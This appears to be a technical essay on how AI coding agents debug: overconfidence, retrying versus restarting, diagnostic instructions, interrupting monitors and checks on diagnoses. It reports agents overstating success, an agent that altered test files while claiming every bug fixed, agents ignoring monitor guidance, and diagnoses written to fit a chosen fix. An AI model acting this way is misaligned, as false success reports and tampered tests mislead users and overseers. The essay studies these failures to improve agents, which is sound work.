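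In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on SWE-bench Verified tasks and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had a separate copy of the same model judge each run. The table gives the judge's average estimate of the chance of success at three points during the run and for the finished patch.

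| Model | Actual success rate | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the runs, but for GPT and Claude it fell about equally in successful and failed runs, so the drop was almost useless as a warning. It then rose again for the finished patch. The copy that judged the patch could read the task and the changed code, but not the record of how the agent produced it. A patch can evidently look convincing to a reader who hasn't seen the agent's difficulties in writing it.

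The two studies seem to disagree about Claude, whose confidence grew in one and fell sharply in the other. They used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself. Kaddour and colleagues also told the judge to look for signs of confusion during the run, which may have lowered its estimates. In one case, a judge gave a one-line patch that failed an 85% chance of being correct. A judge told to look for problems noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

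Neither study measured the tone of an agent's ordinary messages, which is what a user notices. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes a run that offers more direct evidence. The agent wrote that returns "should improve substantially", and they came out near zero. Later it wrote that results would improve as its long jobs kept running, and then that its pipeline was in a "strong state", when its average return was about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. The agent made each forecast after changing code or launching a job, without first running a basic check. It blamed poor results on its settings or on too little training time and never questioned the approach. This is one run, though *ResearchGym* reports subtler versions of this behavior in many others.

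An outcome-only reward doesn't discourage this confident tone. "This fixes the bug" and "this might fix the bug" earn the same reward if the patch is the same. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that training may even encourage overconfidence. It tested an agent on business software, where a malformed request produces an error but a bad business decision usually doesn't. The agent almost always reported success. In one case it had decided, with no evidence in the system, that damaged circuit boards belonged in the fridge, and the code ran without errors. The paper suggests that coding agents learn from tests and error messages to treat code that runs as a completed task, but it didn't test this explanation.

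The way a model generates text may contribute too. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were more confident in their answers when they reasoned first, especially when the answers were wrong. It suggests this may happen because a model predicts each new word from the words before it, so an argument for an answer makes that answer seem more likely. A coding agent often justifies its new fix just before announcing it. If the effect carries over from exam questions to agents, that justification could make the agent sound certain even when it has learned nothing from the last failure.

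## When to diagnose, when to repair and when to start afresh

It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to skip the diagnosis. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a task can succeed where the first failed, even if the agent learned nothing in between. If attempts are quick and a test can show whether one worked, trying again may take less work than finding out what went wrong. Zeller and Google's engineers wrote their advice for people, who can't produce ten separate attempts at a bug in a minute.

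### Repairing a program or asking for a new one

In self-repair, a model receives its failed program, usually with the test output, and writes a corrected one. This nearly always beats a single attempt, but it uses more attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares it with blind resampling, which makes the same number of attempts from the original prompt without showing the model its failures.

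On APPS, a set of Python interview and competition problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each problem and repaired each failed one once. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failed one ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Repair helped a little when the model had many drafts, one of which might be nearly right, but not when it kept working on the same two.

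It was also hard to predict when repair would beat starting afresh, because the programs a model can easily repair tend to be for problems it can easily solve from scratch. GPT-4's poor explanations of the faults seem to have held repair back. When human programmers explained the faults instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could often fix a program once someone had told it what was wrong, so these results are mainly evidence that diagnosis needs to be good, and not that it should be skipped.

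### Four kinds of retry

Self-repair changes two things at once. The model sees its own failed code, and it also learns what the test reported. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, tried 378 short Python tasks once. Each then had up to eight retries at every task it had failed, in one of four conditions:

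- **Blind resampling** repeats the original prompt.
- **Placebo** adds the failed program and a notice that it is incorrect.
- **Feedback** adds the failed program, the input that broke it, the expected result and the actual result.
- **Reflection** adds the same material as feedback and tells the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The table gives the share of all tasks solved after eight retries, with the number of tokens the model generated.

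| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 0.749 (63,000) | 0.778 (76,000) | 0.820 (49,000) |
| Placebo | 0.688 (90,000) | 0.709 (89,000) | 0.802 (59,000) |
| Feedback | 0.688 (129,000) | 0.735 (84,000) | 0.810 (55,000) |
| Reflection | 0.688 (345,000) | 0.743 (284,000) | 0.828 (122,000) |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. Retrying with feedback raised this by 12.2 percentage points, but blind resampling raised it by 18.3 points with half the tokens, so the gain over no retry is not evidence that the feedback helped. At 7B the four conditions were statistically tied, though reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling.

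The test output gave no measurable improvement over the placebo at any model size. This is surprising, because the feedback included inputs from the same tests used to score the answers, which should have given it an unfair advantage. Perhaps models this small can't turn a failing input into a correct explanation. That would fit what Olausson and colleagues found, but Verma didn't check the explanations.

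#### Anchoring

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed attempt tends to produce nearly the same thing again. Verma scored how similar each program's text was to the previous one's, with 1 meaning identical. Between 33% and 68% of retries scored above 0.95 when the model could see its failed program, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced these near-copies by about a third, which wasn't enough to make it worthwhile.

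Adding two solved examples from other tasks gave the model a similar amount of code but made no significant difference, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the penalty. The penalty also appeared in a second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder.

Verma argues that anchoring does less harm as models improve, because a better model is anchored to a better first attempt. Across six set-ups, the penalty had a correlation of 0.96 with the quality of first attempts. This is partly because Verma counts the penalty over all tasks, though a model retries only the ones it failed, and the weakest model failed 80% of them while the strongest failed 29%. Counted over failed tasks alone, the placebo penalty is about 17 points for both the weakest model and the 3B Qwen model, and the correlation falls to about 0.6. The two largest models still have the smallest penalties, so the trend probably exists, but six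 set-ups are too few to establish where anchoring stops mattering.

Verma also recommends stopping after about two retries. But the first two retries produced only about half of the total gain, so on tasks that need this few resources, stopping there would lose the other half.

### Agents that change approach can still be anchored

The complaint that agents jump from one approach to the next may be compatible with Verma's finding that models stayed close to their failed programs. Verma measured the text of the code, and an agent can replace nearly all of its code while keeping the assumption that made the last version fail. For example, an agent that swaps its database for online storage while the network is down would look unanchored by this measure, even though it still assumes the network works.

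Changing approach in the middle of a run also differs from blind resampling, because the failed attempts and whatever the agent concluded from them are still in the prompt, and its edits are still in the files. In the "sudo: not found" run, the agent's statement that it lacked privileges stayed in the prompt while it moved from directory to directory. A blind retry would have removed that statement. So Verma's results support clearing the prompt and starting again, but not announcing a new plan and continuing in the same run.

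They also come from short functions, which take almost no work to write again, and from tasks where the model could always use tests to decide when to stop. An agent in a large project often has neither advantage.

### When failures share a cause

Trying again works only if the next attempt can turn out differently. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.3 chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

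1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

For three attempts, this is 1 − 0.343, or 65.7%.

Now suppose that a false premise blocks 40% of tasks, because the model makes the same wrong assumption every time, and that attempts at the other 60% succeed half the time. The chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Attempts | Independent failures | 40% of tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 52.5% |
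| 10 | 97.2% | 59.9% |

The second column never exceeds 60%, regardless of the number of attempts. But both cases have the same result after one attempt, so a benchmark that scores single attempts can't distinguish them.

Real software tasks look much more like the second case. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. If every run had an independent 68% chance of success, we would expect all eight runs to fail on about 0.02 tasks. In fact, all eight failed on 28 tasks and all eight succeeded on 77. In the repair records that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, attempts at the same task also tended to end alike. A measure of this similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means they always end alike.

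Failed attempts may share a cause other than a false premise, such as faulty tests or a task that requires knowledge the model lacks. And some false premises occur in only one run. In one Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues examined, the agent searched for the wrong class at step 6. They resumed the run 32 times from just before that step and 32 times from just after it. The agent succeeded 9 times from before the step and never from after it. A fresh start can avoid a mistake like that because the agent doesn't make it every time. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, only finding the mistake will help.

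Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found something similar outside programming. They collected 536 failures by teams of cooperating agents on web tasks. Up to three complete reruns repaired at most 6.9% of them, even when the agents reflected on the failure or a separate critic reviewed it. A single intervention at the step suspected of causing the failure repaired 20.15%. But they ran the model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so the reruns were less likely than usual to turn out differently.

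#### Debugging decay

Shared causes also complicate a popular finding about repeated repair. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models write short Python functions and repair the failed ones up to five times. They fitted the effectiveness of each attempt to an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Effectiveness after *t* repairs is E₀e^(−λ*t*), where E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness therefore halves every ln 2/λ repairs. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ was about 0.97, so effectiveness halved after 0.7 repairs and fell by 80% after 1.7. According to the paper, most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

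The curve doesn't show that a model gets worse at debugging. It starts at the share of problems solved before any debugging, and each later attempt includes only the problems that earlier attempts failed to solve. In the example with 40% of tasks blocked, the success rate on the tasks still unsolved falls from 30% to 21% to 14% over three attempts, although the model's chance of solving each task stays the same.

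Adnan and Kuhn's experiment with fresh starts is better evidence. They kept the limit of six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, when they expected effectiveness to have fallen by 50% or by 80%. With the earlier restart, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. All nine models in their table improved with at least one of the two timings, though two did slightly worse with the earlier one. This fits anchoring, since the restart removed the failed code without adding attempts. The specific numbers are of little use for current models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem too quickly for them to fit a curve.

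### Starting again in a large project

A new attempt at a bug in a large project costs much more than a new function, because the agent has to find and read the relevant code again. Xu and colleagues tested whether it is still worthwhile. Their base model, Qwen3.5-27B, resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Pro. With about 16% more tokens in a single longer run it resolved 51.7%, and with about 17% more tokens divided between two restarts it resolved 53.2%. (Prompting it to reflect periodically gave 52.6%.)

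The restarts solved 6.0% of the tasks the original runs had failed, and failed 3.6% of those the original runs had solved. Restarting seems slightly better than carrying on, but the 1.5-point difference could be noise. Xu and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±2.6 points for another comparison on the same benchmark.

Srinivasan and colleagues got a much worse result for restarts. They used recorded runs to work out what would have happened if an agent had stopped at 20,000 tokens and started again, with a limit of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens across both attempts. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. In one typical case, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the less promising half of the runs solved 20.7%. Each restarted run had only 55,000 tokens left and had to repeat the exploration.

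These restarts relied on predictors that couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones on the same task. The result is strong evidence against abandoning an unfinished run because it looks unpromising, but weaker evidence about whether an agent should start afresh after its finished change has failed.

#### When to restart

Shen and colleagues base the decision on two probabilities. V is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from its current position. R is the chance that a fresh run succeeds with the remaining budget. The agent should restart when R is greater than V, preferably by some margin.

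They estimated V by restoring failed runs at many different steps and letting the agent continue several times from each. Restarting at the first step where R exceeded V by 10 points would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody restarts a run that would have succeeded. But when they ran 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

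Badly timed restarts lowered expected success. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07. Restarting where a model acting as judge had marked the first mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the two newest judges marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. On failed runs, 66% of the judges' labels marked a step where the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen.

An agent can't use this method during ordinary work, since measuring V took an average of 331 continuations per run. But the measurements do suggest that a restart should go further back than the last edit. In 35 of 47 failed runs, the largest fall in V came at or before the agent's first edit, so undoing only the last edit would leave the agent with the same wrong idea. The exact steps are uncertain, but the usual order, a wrong idea followed by a wrong edit, matches the runs that Shen and colleagues read closely.

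#### What to keep

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a restart that keeps some of the earlier work. A small model monitored each run and raised an alarm when failure seemed likely. Qwen3.6-27B resolved 66.6% of the test tasks without restarts and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch after each alarm. The figure was 71.8% when the new run could also inspect the old edits and apply them. Those edits were off by default and came with a warning that they were unverified.

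Wang and colleagues left out the old conversation because they had noticed that written summaries anchored the new run to the faulty reasoning. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, found no such harm. They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini at real Python bugs, restored the original files and retried each one in five ways.

| What the new attempt received | Failures resolved | Resolved retries that failed other tests |
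|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the old attempt | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| Automatic digest of the test results | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

None of the gains in the middle column is statistically significant, but they are all in the opposite direction from Verma's results. The larger GPT-5.4 showed similar gains with even more uncertainty. So there is no good reason to assume that a current model will do better if it never sees its failure.

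Some of the apparent benefit may have little to do with diagnosis. Without any record of the last attempt, 31% of retries ended before the agent had edited a source file, compared with 14% with the transcript. Telling the agent only that the last attempt had failed made no significant difference, so the details in the transcript probably mattered.

The choice of record mattered less than the bug. In 63 of the 181 cases, all five retries failed. If the retries had been independent and had the success rates in the table, that would have happened in about 19 cases.

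### A rule for choosing

The retry calculation can also show when a diagnostic test is worth running. Let *B* be the probability, given the failures so far, that a false premise is blocking the task. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds when nothing is blocking it, *c* the cost of an attempt and *d* the cost of the test. Let *s* be the chance that, if a false premise is blocking the task, the test exposes it and lets the agent correct it.

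An immediate retry succeeds with probability (1 − B)*q* and costs *c*. Testing first and then retrying succeeds with probability (1 − B + *s*B)*q* and costs *c* + *d*. The second option gives more success per unit of cost when

d/c < s × B/(1 − B)

In words, the agent should test first if the effort of the test, measured in attempts, is less than the odds that the premise is false multiplied by the chance that the test reveals this. The value of *q* cancels out, although it affects how quickly B rises.

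In the example with 40% of tasks blocked, B is 57% after one failure, 73% after two and 84% after three. The odds double each time, from 1.3 to 2.7 to 5.3. If a test finds the premise 80% of the time, it is worth running after the first failure even if it takes slightly more effort than another attempt. Most useful tests take far less. Running `id -u` in the `sudo` run would have taken one command. A test that takes a tenth of the effort of an attempt and finds the premise 80% of the time is worth running whenever B is above about 11%.

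A laborious investigation can wait until several attempts have failed. If it takes as much work as three attempts and succeeds half the time, it is worth doing only once the odds exceed 6, which in this example happens after four failures.

Whether the agent tests or retries makes a large difference even when a test takes as much effort as an attempt. Suppose the agent has room for three attempts and replaces the second with a test that works 80% of the time. In the blocked case, its chance of success rises from 52.5% to 61%, which is higher than any number of retries alone could reach. If the failures are independent and there is no premise to find, its chance drops from 65.7% to 51%. Always diagnosing can therefore be as wasteful as never diagnosing.

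An agent has to estimate B. The estimate should increase when two separate attempts fail with the same error, and decrease when an error comes and goes, like a network timeout. The formula also assumes that a test never misleads, although a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis.

#### How reliable is the checker?

Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct result. Verma and Olausson and colleagues used the same tests to decide when to stop retrying and to score the result, so any patch that passed counted as correct. In a real project, a wrong patch may pass the tests.

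Suppose an attempt is correct 30% of the time, a wrong one passes the tests 10% of the time, and the agent stops at the first patch that passes. After up to three attempts, the agent has a correct patch in 61% of cases and a wrong patch that passes the tests in 14%. With only one attempt, it would have a wrong patch that passes in 7% of cases.

Blocked tasks are worse, because every patch for them is wrong. The chance that at least one passes anyway is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. With an unreliable checker, more retries therefore make it more likely that a failure goes unnoticed. The last column of the table from Ye and colleagues suggests that retrying may be especially risky when the agent has seen the test results, perhaps because it writes its patch to pass those tests. The counts are small, and Ye and colleagues ran this check after seeing their main results.

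#### Choosing the next step

1. If a new attempt is cheap, the checker is reliable and the failure may be random, try again from the original prompt and the original files. With a small model, leave out the failed attempt.
2. If a cheap test could reveal a false premise, run it before the next edit, even after a single failure.
3. Repair the existing work if the evidence identifies a cause and the files can still be put right. In 800 saved situations that Xu and colleagues judged recoverable, their base model succeeded 42.7% of the time when both conditions held and 12.8% when neither did. (Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks.)
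4. If repairs continue well beyond the five or so steps typical of successful recoveries, question the diagnosis, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. If no test can settle it, start afresh from before the first edit. Keep the test results and offer the old edits as optional, but leave out untested conclusions about the cause.
5. If the fresh start fails in the same way, stop resampling. The cause is probably in the task, the environment or something the model assumes every time, and the agent needs new evidence or a person's help.

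## How to instruct an agent to find the cause before changing code

An agent can satisfy the instruction "find the root cause first" just by naming a cause. In step 2 of the `sudo` run, the agent did this by writing that it lacked privileges, which it never checked. A useful instruction must also require a test that could disprove that cause and a record of the result.

### A procedure and a sample instruction

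These steps adapt Zeller's scientific debugging to a coding agent:

1. Reproduce the failure with one command. The agent will need the same command later to tell whether the failure has gone.
2. Record what the command printed, and keep that separate from what it might mean. `sudo: not found` is an observation, while "I don't have permission" is a guess.
3. List at least two causes that could each produce this result. After a failed fix, include any assumption that all the attempts so far have shared.
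4. Choose the cheapest test for which the causes predict different results. Write down the predictions, then run the test.
5. Change one thing. If the failure remains, undo the change before trying another.
6. Log each cause that a test ruled out, together with the result that ruled it out.

A user can put a short version in the standing instructions that the scaffold adds to every prompt:

```text
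When a test or command fails and the error doesn't name the fault:
- Reproduce it with one command. Copy the exact result into debug-log.md.
- List at least two possible causes, including anything your failed fixes all assumed.
- Pick the cheapest test that tells them apart. Write what each cause predicts, then run it.
- Don't edit the program until a result favours one cause over the others. Temporary print statements are fine.
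- Make one change. If it doesn't work, undo it.
- Log what you ruled out and how. Read the log before your next fix.
- If you can't find a test that separates the causes, tell me what you don't know.
```

The first line exempts errors such as a misspelled variable, where the procedure would take longer than the fix. The log goes in a file so it survives if the scaffold deletes the agent's reasoning. The last line lets the agent stop without inventing a cause.

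### The procedure applied to a small bug

Suppose a shop has a program that totals its orders for a month. It loads the orders from a file, keeps those that satisfy `start <= placed < end`, removes any with a repeated order number, and adds up the rest. A test for January 2026 sets `end` to 31 January and expects a total of 300, but the program returns 280.

Without the instruction, the agent's log might look like this:

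| Attempt | Explanation | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The comparison leaves out the end date | Replaces `<` with `<=` | 280 |
| 2 | The duplicate filter is removing a valid order | Turns off the filter | 280 |
| 3 | The end date should cover the whole day | Adds one day to `end` | 300 |

The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug. Its third explanation is correct, but the first two changes are still in the code. The program now counts an order placed at exactly midnight on 1 February as a January order, and it counts duplicate orders twice. The test covers neither case, so it passes.

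With the instruction, the log might look like this:

1. **Observed:** 280 instead of 300, on two runs. The missing order is for 20, has a time of 15:00 on 31 January, and is the last line of the file.
2. **Possible causes:** (a) the date limits exclude it; (b) the duplicate filter removes it; (c) the loader skips the last line.
3. **Test:** in a copy of the data, change only the order's date, to 30 January. Cause (a) predicts 300. Causes (b) and (c) predict 280.
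4. **Result:** 300. Ruled out (b) and (c).
5. **Next test:** print `end`, to see whether the comparison is wrong or the limit is too early. It is 00:00 on 31 January, so the program loses the whole day. Changing `<` to `<=` would recover only an order placed at midnight. Ruled out that fix.
6. **Change:** `placed < end + 1 day`. Total: 300.

This agent ran two small tests and made one edit. The other made three edits and added two bugs.

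### What instructions achieve

Many programmers now share instructions as "skills", text files that a scaffold can load into the prompt. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 published programming skills on ten tasks each, using four combinations of model and scaffold. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. For 92 of the skills, the difference was not statistically significant.

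Ten tasks are too few to detect a modest effect, and none of the skills was a debugging procedure. One exception to the average result was a skill for the testing tool Vitest, which raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points. Without the skill, the agent installed the tools it needed in only four of the ten tasks, and in the others it submitted code without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations nearly always installed the tools anyway, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

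An instruction to diagnose failures will probably help most with an agent that would otherwise skip the diagnosis. Before adding the instruction, a user can check the agent's old logs to see whether it skips this step.

Skills can also do harm. In one task, the agent copied a file location from a skill's template instead of using the one the task specified, so 14 of 16 checks failed. This is a reason to keep a debugging instruction short and leave out sample commands the agent might copy. Longer instructions also use more tokens. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) found that web-development skills raised token costs by 72% to 394% while slightly lowering the pass rate.

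#### Periodic reflection

Another common instruction is to stop at intervals and review the work. The idea goes back to two methods from 2023. In Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong and uses the note in its next attempt. In Self-Debug, a model corrects a program using test results and its own explanation of the code. Verma's reflection condition applied the same idea to short functions and gained little over blind resampling.

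Xu and colleagues tested periodic reflection on larger projects with Qwen3.5-27B. On SWE-bench Pro, it raised the resolve rate from 50.8% to 52.6%. The agent solved 6.6% of the tasks only with reflection and 4.8% only without it. Some of this difference is chance, since two runs of the same agent rarely solve exactly the same tasks. The two restarts described earlier did slightly better with about as many tokens, so it isn't clear that reflection helped more than the extra computation.

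On SWE-bench Verified, periodic reflection made no difference (74.5% against 74.6%). Only 17.8% of the original runs there had recoverable mistakes, compared with 43.6% on Pro, so there was less for reflection to correct.

The main problem with periodic reflection is that the agent often finds faults that aren't there. It began a correction in 71.5% of 400 saved situations where nothing had gone wrong. When something had gone wrong, its diagnosis matched an independent evaluator's only 55.8% of the time.

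A wrong critique can also be worse than none. Xu and colleagues trained a version of the model to recover from mistakes, then restarted it from saved points in its runs and varied only the critique it received. It recovered 62.9% of the time with its own critique, 39.8% with no critique, and 25.6% with a fluent but misleading one. The misleading critique also raised the rate at which the model broke working tests, from 6.8% to 18.9%.

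### When to ask for a diagnosis

These results suggest that agents should reflect promptly in response to evidence rather than at fixed intervals. When Xu and colleagues delayed the model's own critique by five turns, recovery fell from 62.9% to 46.0%. An agent should therefore stop and diagnose when a reproducible failure contradicts what it predicted, when a fix leaves the failure unchanged, or when new output conflicts with an assumption in its log. It usually doesn't need to stop for a single network timeout.

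Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends its ordinary mode for errors with a clear stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error) and its special debugging mode after the obvious fixes have failed. Delaying diagnosis until then makes sense when it requires a long investigation, but not when it takes only a quick test like `id -u`.

Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs often become bound to fail before there is any visible sign, so an agent that reflects only after an error may do so too late. Asking it to reflect more often would bring back the false alarms, so it is better to add a specific check after any step that much of the later work depends on. In the website run, this would have meant running `pwd` after changing directory.

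### Ways to enforce the order

#### Published debugging skills

An agent can ignore an instruction or only appear to follow it. Some published skills try to prevent this with stricter wording. The best known come from *Superpowers*, a collection by Jesse Vincent and the company Prime Radiant that has about 271,000 stars on GitHub. It includes a skill for debugging and another that tells the agent to check that a bug is fixed before reporting success.

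Nous Research's *Systematic Debugging*, which adapts the debugging skill, forbids any fix until the agent has investigated the root cause. The agent must first build a command that fails on the user's exact symptom. It then ranks three to five hypotheses by likelihood and by how easily a test could refute them. It states what each one predicts and tests them one variable at a time.

Most of this is good advice, but I'd change two parts. The page requires the full process even for simple bugs, which wastes effort when the error message already shows the fault. It also tells the agent that three failed fixes mean the program's architecture is wrong. The cause could equally be a network outage, in which case redesigning the program would be another change of approach without a diagnosis. The page gives no data for its claim that systematic debugging fixes 95% of bugs on the first attempt, compared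 with 40% for random fixes.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a similar instruction. The agent must refuse to edit until it can explain every step from the cause to the symptom. It must also predict which inputs will fail and which will pass, and test that prediction before changing anything. The prediction is the more useful requirement, because an agent can write a complete explanation without running any tests.

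#### Debugging modes and restricted tools

Some products are built so that the agent looks for the cause before attempting a fix. In Cursor's *Debug Mode*, the agent proposes several causes, adds log statements to the code, and asks the user to reproduce the bug. It makes a fix only after reading the logs. Having to wait for the user makes it harder for the agent to skip this step. In JetBrains' stricter *Debug Mode*, the agent, Junie, inspects the running program through a debugger and doesn't change the source code unless the user explicitly asks. Neither company's documentation gives a success rate.

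A scaffold can also limit which tools the agent may use at each stage. According to Smytzek and colleagues, RepairAgent does this as it moves between understanding a bug, collecting information and trying fixes. These restrictions could make it gather information before the first fix. But they evidently didn't ensure a new diagnosis after a fix failed, because RepairAgent often proposed another without explaining why the last one had failed.

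#### A separate agent that may not edit

Another option is to have one agent diagnose the fault and another write the fix. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, built such a system for security bugs. (They are a different team from the one that tested periodic reflection.) One agent collects the relevant code. A root-cause agent then explains the fault and suggests where the program needs a check, without writing any code. Other agents plan, write and test the patch, and a reflection agent examines any failures.

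They tested it on 19 Java bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge. The table shows how many each system fixed.

| System | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Separate agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

Separate agents did about as well as a single agent when using GPT-5, but considerably worse when using Claude. On the ten bugs that both systems fixed with GPT-5, the separate agents typically used about five times as many tokens.

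This is weak evidence against separating the diagnosis. The system divided up all of the work, so the trouble may have come from passing information between so many agents. The study also used a small sample of 19 bugs and counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, so it would have missed any improvement from fixing root causes instead of symptoms.

A root-cause agent also does little good if the system doesn't return to it when a fix fails. On one ZooKeeper bug that the system eventually fixed with GPT-5, the root-cause agent ran 3 times, while the agent that plans patches ran 18 times. Most failed patches therefore led to another plan without a new root-cause analysis, although the reflection agent may have revised the diagnosis itself.

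It may make more sense to use a separate agent only for hard bugs. In *ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026), a coordinating agent examines the bug, then chooses how many agents to use. It used a single agent for 73% of syntax and logic errors and up to four for complex bugs, such as those that depend on the timing of parallel processes. Majdoub and colleagues report 4% to 9% better fix precision than teams of fixed size, with 32% fewer agents on average.

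Nous Research suggests a smaller version of the same idea, in which a second agent investigates a complicated bug and is told to report its findings without fixing anything. An agent with a command line can still change files, so giving it a disposable copy of the project is safer.

The team can also divide up the investigation. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) assigns each hypothesis to a supervising agent, which judges it against evidence that an exploring agent finds in the code. If there isn't enough evidence, the supervisor can ask for more.

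#### A monitor that interrupts

An outside monitor can intervene even when the agent doesn't notice a problem. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes one that Meta tested with its own programmers. At fixed intervals, a second model checks the run so far for repeated actions, departures from the user's instructions, and faulty tool calls. If it finds any, the scaffold adds guidance to the agent's prompt without showing it to the user. The monitor runs while the agent works, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

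Meta's classifiers found at least one of these problems in about 29% of 42,920 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% of runs vs. 2.2%), so a newer or larger model won't necessarily remove the need for a monitor.

Agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. A run counted as recovered if a model judged that the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and made clear progress over the next 15 steps, even if the agent didn't finish the task correctly. The figures have no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents recovered before the guidance arrived.

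Meta's 15-day production trial, which turned the monitor on for half of the traffic, is better evidence. With the monitor, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Sessions with the monitor also used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These averages include sessions in which the monitor never intervened, so its effect was probably larger where it did. Still, the improvements are much smaller than a recovery rate of 91% suggests, and none of these figures measures whether the agent's code was correct.

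Nanda and colleagues examined runs that hadn't recovered and found that the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them. Even an agent that follows the guidance may not diagnose the failure, because the guidance usually tells it to reflect and take a different path. The agent could then stop repeating a failed attempt but switch to another approach without learning why the first one failed. To prompt a diagnosis, a monitor should probably ask the agent for a test that could disprove its current explanation, though Meta didn't try this.

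### How to check the diagnosis

An agent's report that the tests pass isn't enough to show that the bug is fixed. In the patching study, Claude Code reported success on all 19 bugs, but when Xu, Sheng and colleagues ran the full tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had modified the test files. So the first step is to run the original tests independently. Three further checks assess the diagnosis, with the order-total bug as an example of what each can catch.

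**Did the diagnosis predict something new?** If `end` means midnight at the start of the end date, a report that starts and ends on 31 January will be empty even if the shop made sales that day, a problem nobody had reported. The agent can run a one-day report on the old code for a day with sales. A total of zero would support the diagnosis far better than explaining the original failure again.

**Does undoing the fix bring the failure back?** Removing the extra day should return the total to 280. An agent should undo each change separately. In the first log, restoring `<` or turning the duplicate filter back on leaves the total at 300, so neither change was part of the fix.

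**Do related cases pass?** The January report should include an order from 23:59 on 31 January, exclude one from midnight on 1 February, and still remove duplicates. The patch from the first log fails the midnight and duplicate cases.

No single check is enough. A patch that added 20 to every January total would pass the second check, because removing it would bring back the failure, but it would fail the third when someone tried different orders. If a bug appears only sometimes, the agent should also repeat the second check several times, since the failure might go away or come back by chance.

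### Diagnoses written to fit the fix

An agent can also follow the procedure in form while working backwards from a fix it has already chosen. Suppose it looks at the order program and decides that the duplicate filter is to blame. It then writes this log entry:

> Observed: an order for 20 is missing. Possible causes: a rounding error or the duplicate filter. Test: I printed the filter's output, and the order is not in it. Root cause: the duplicate filter removes a valid order.

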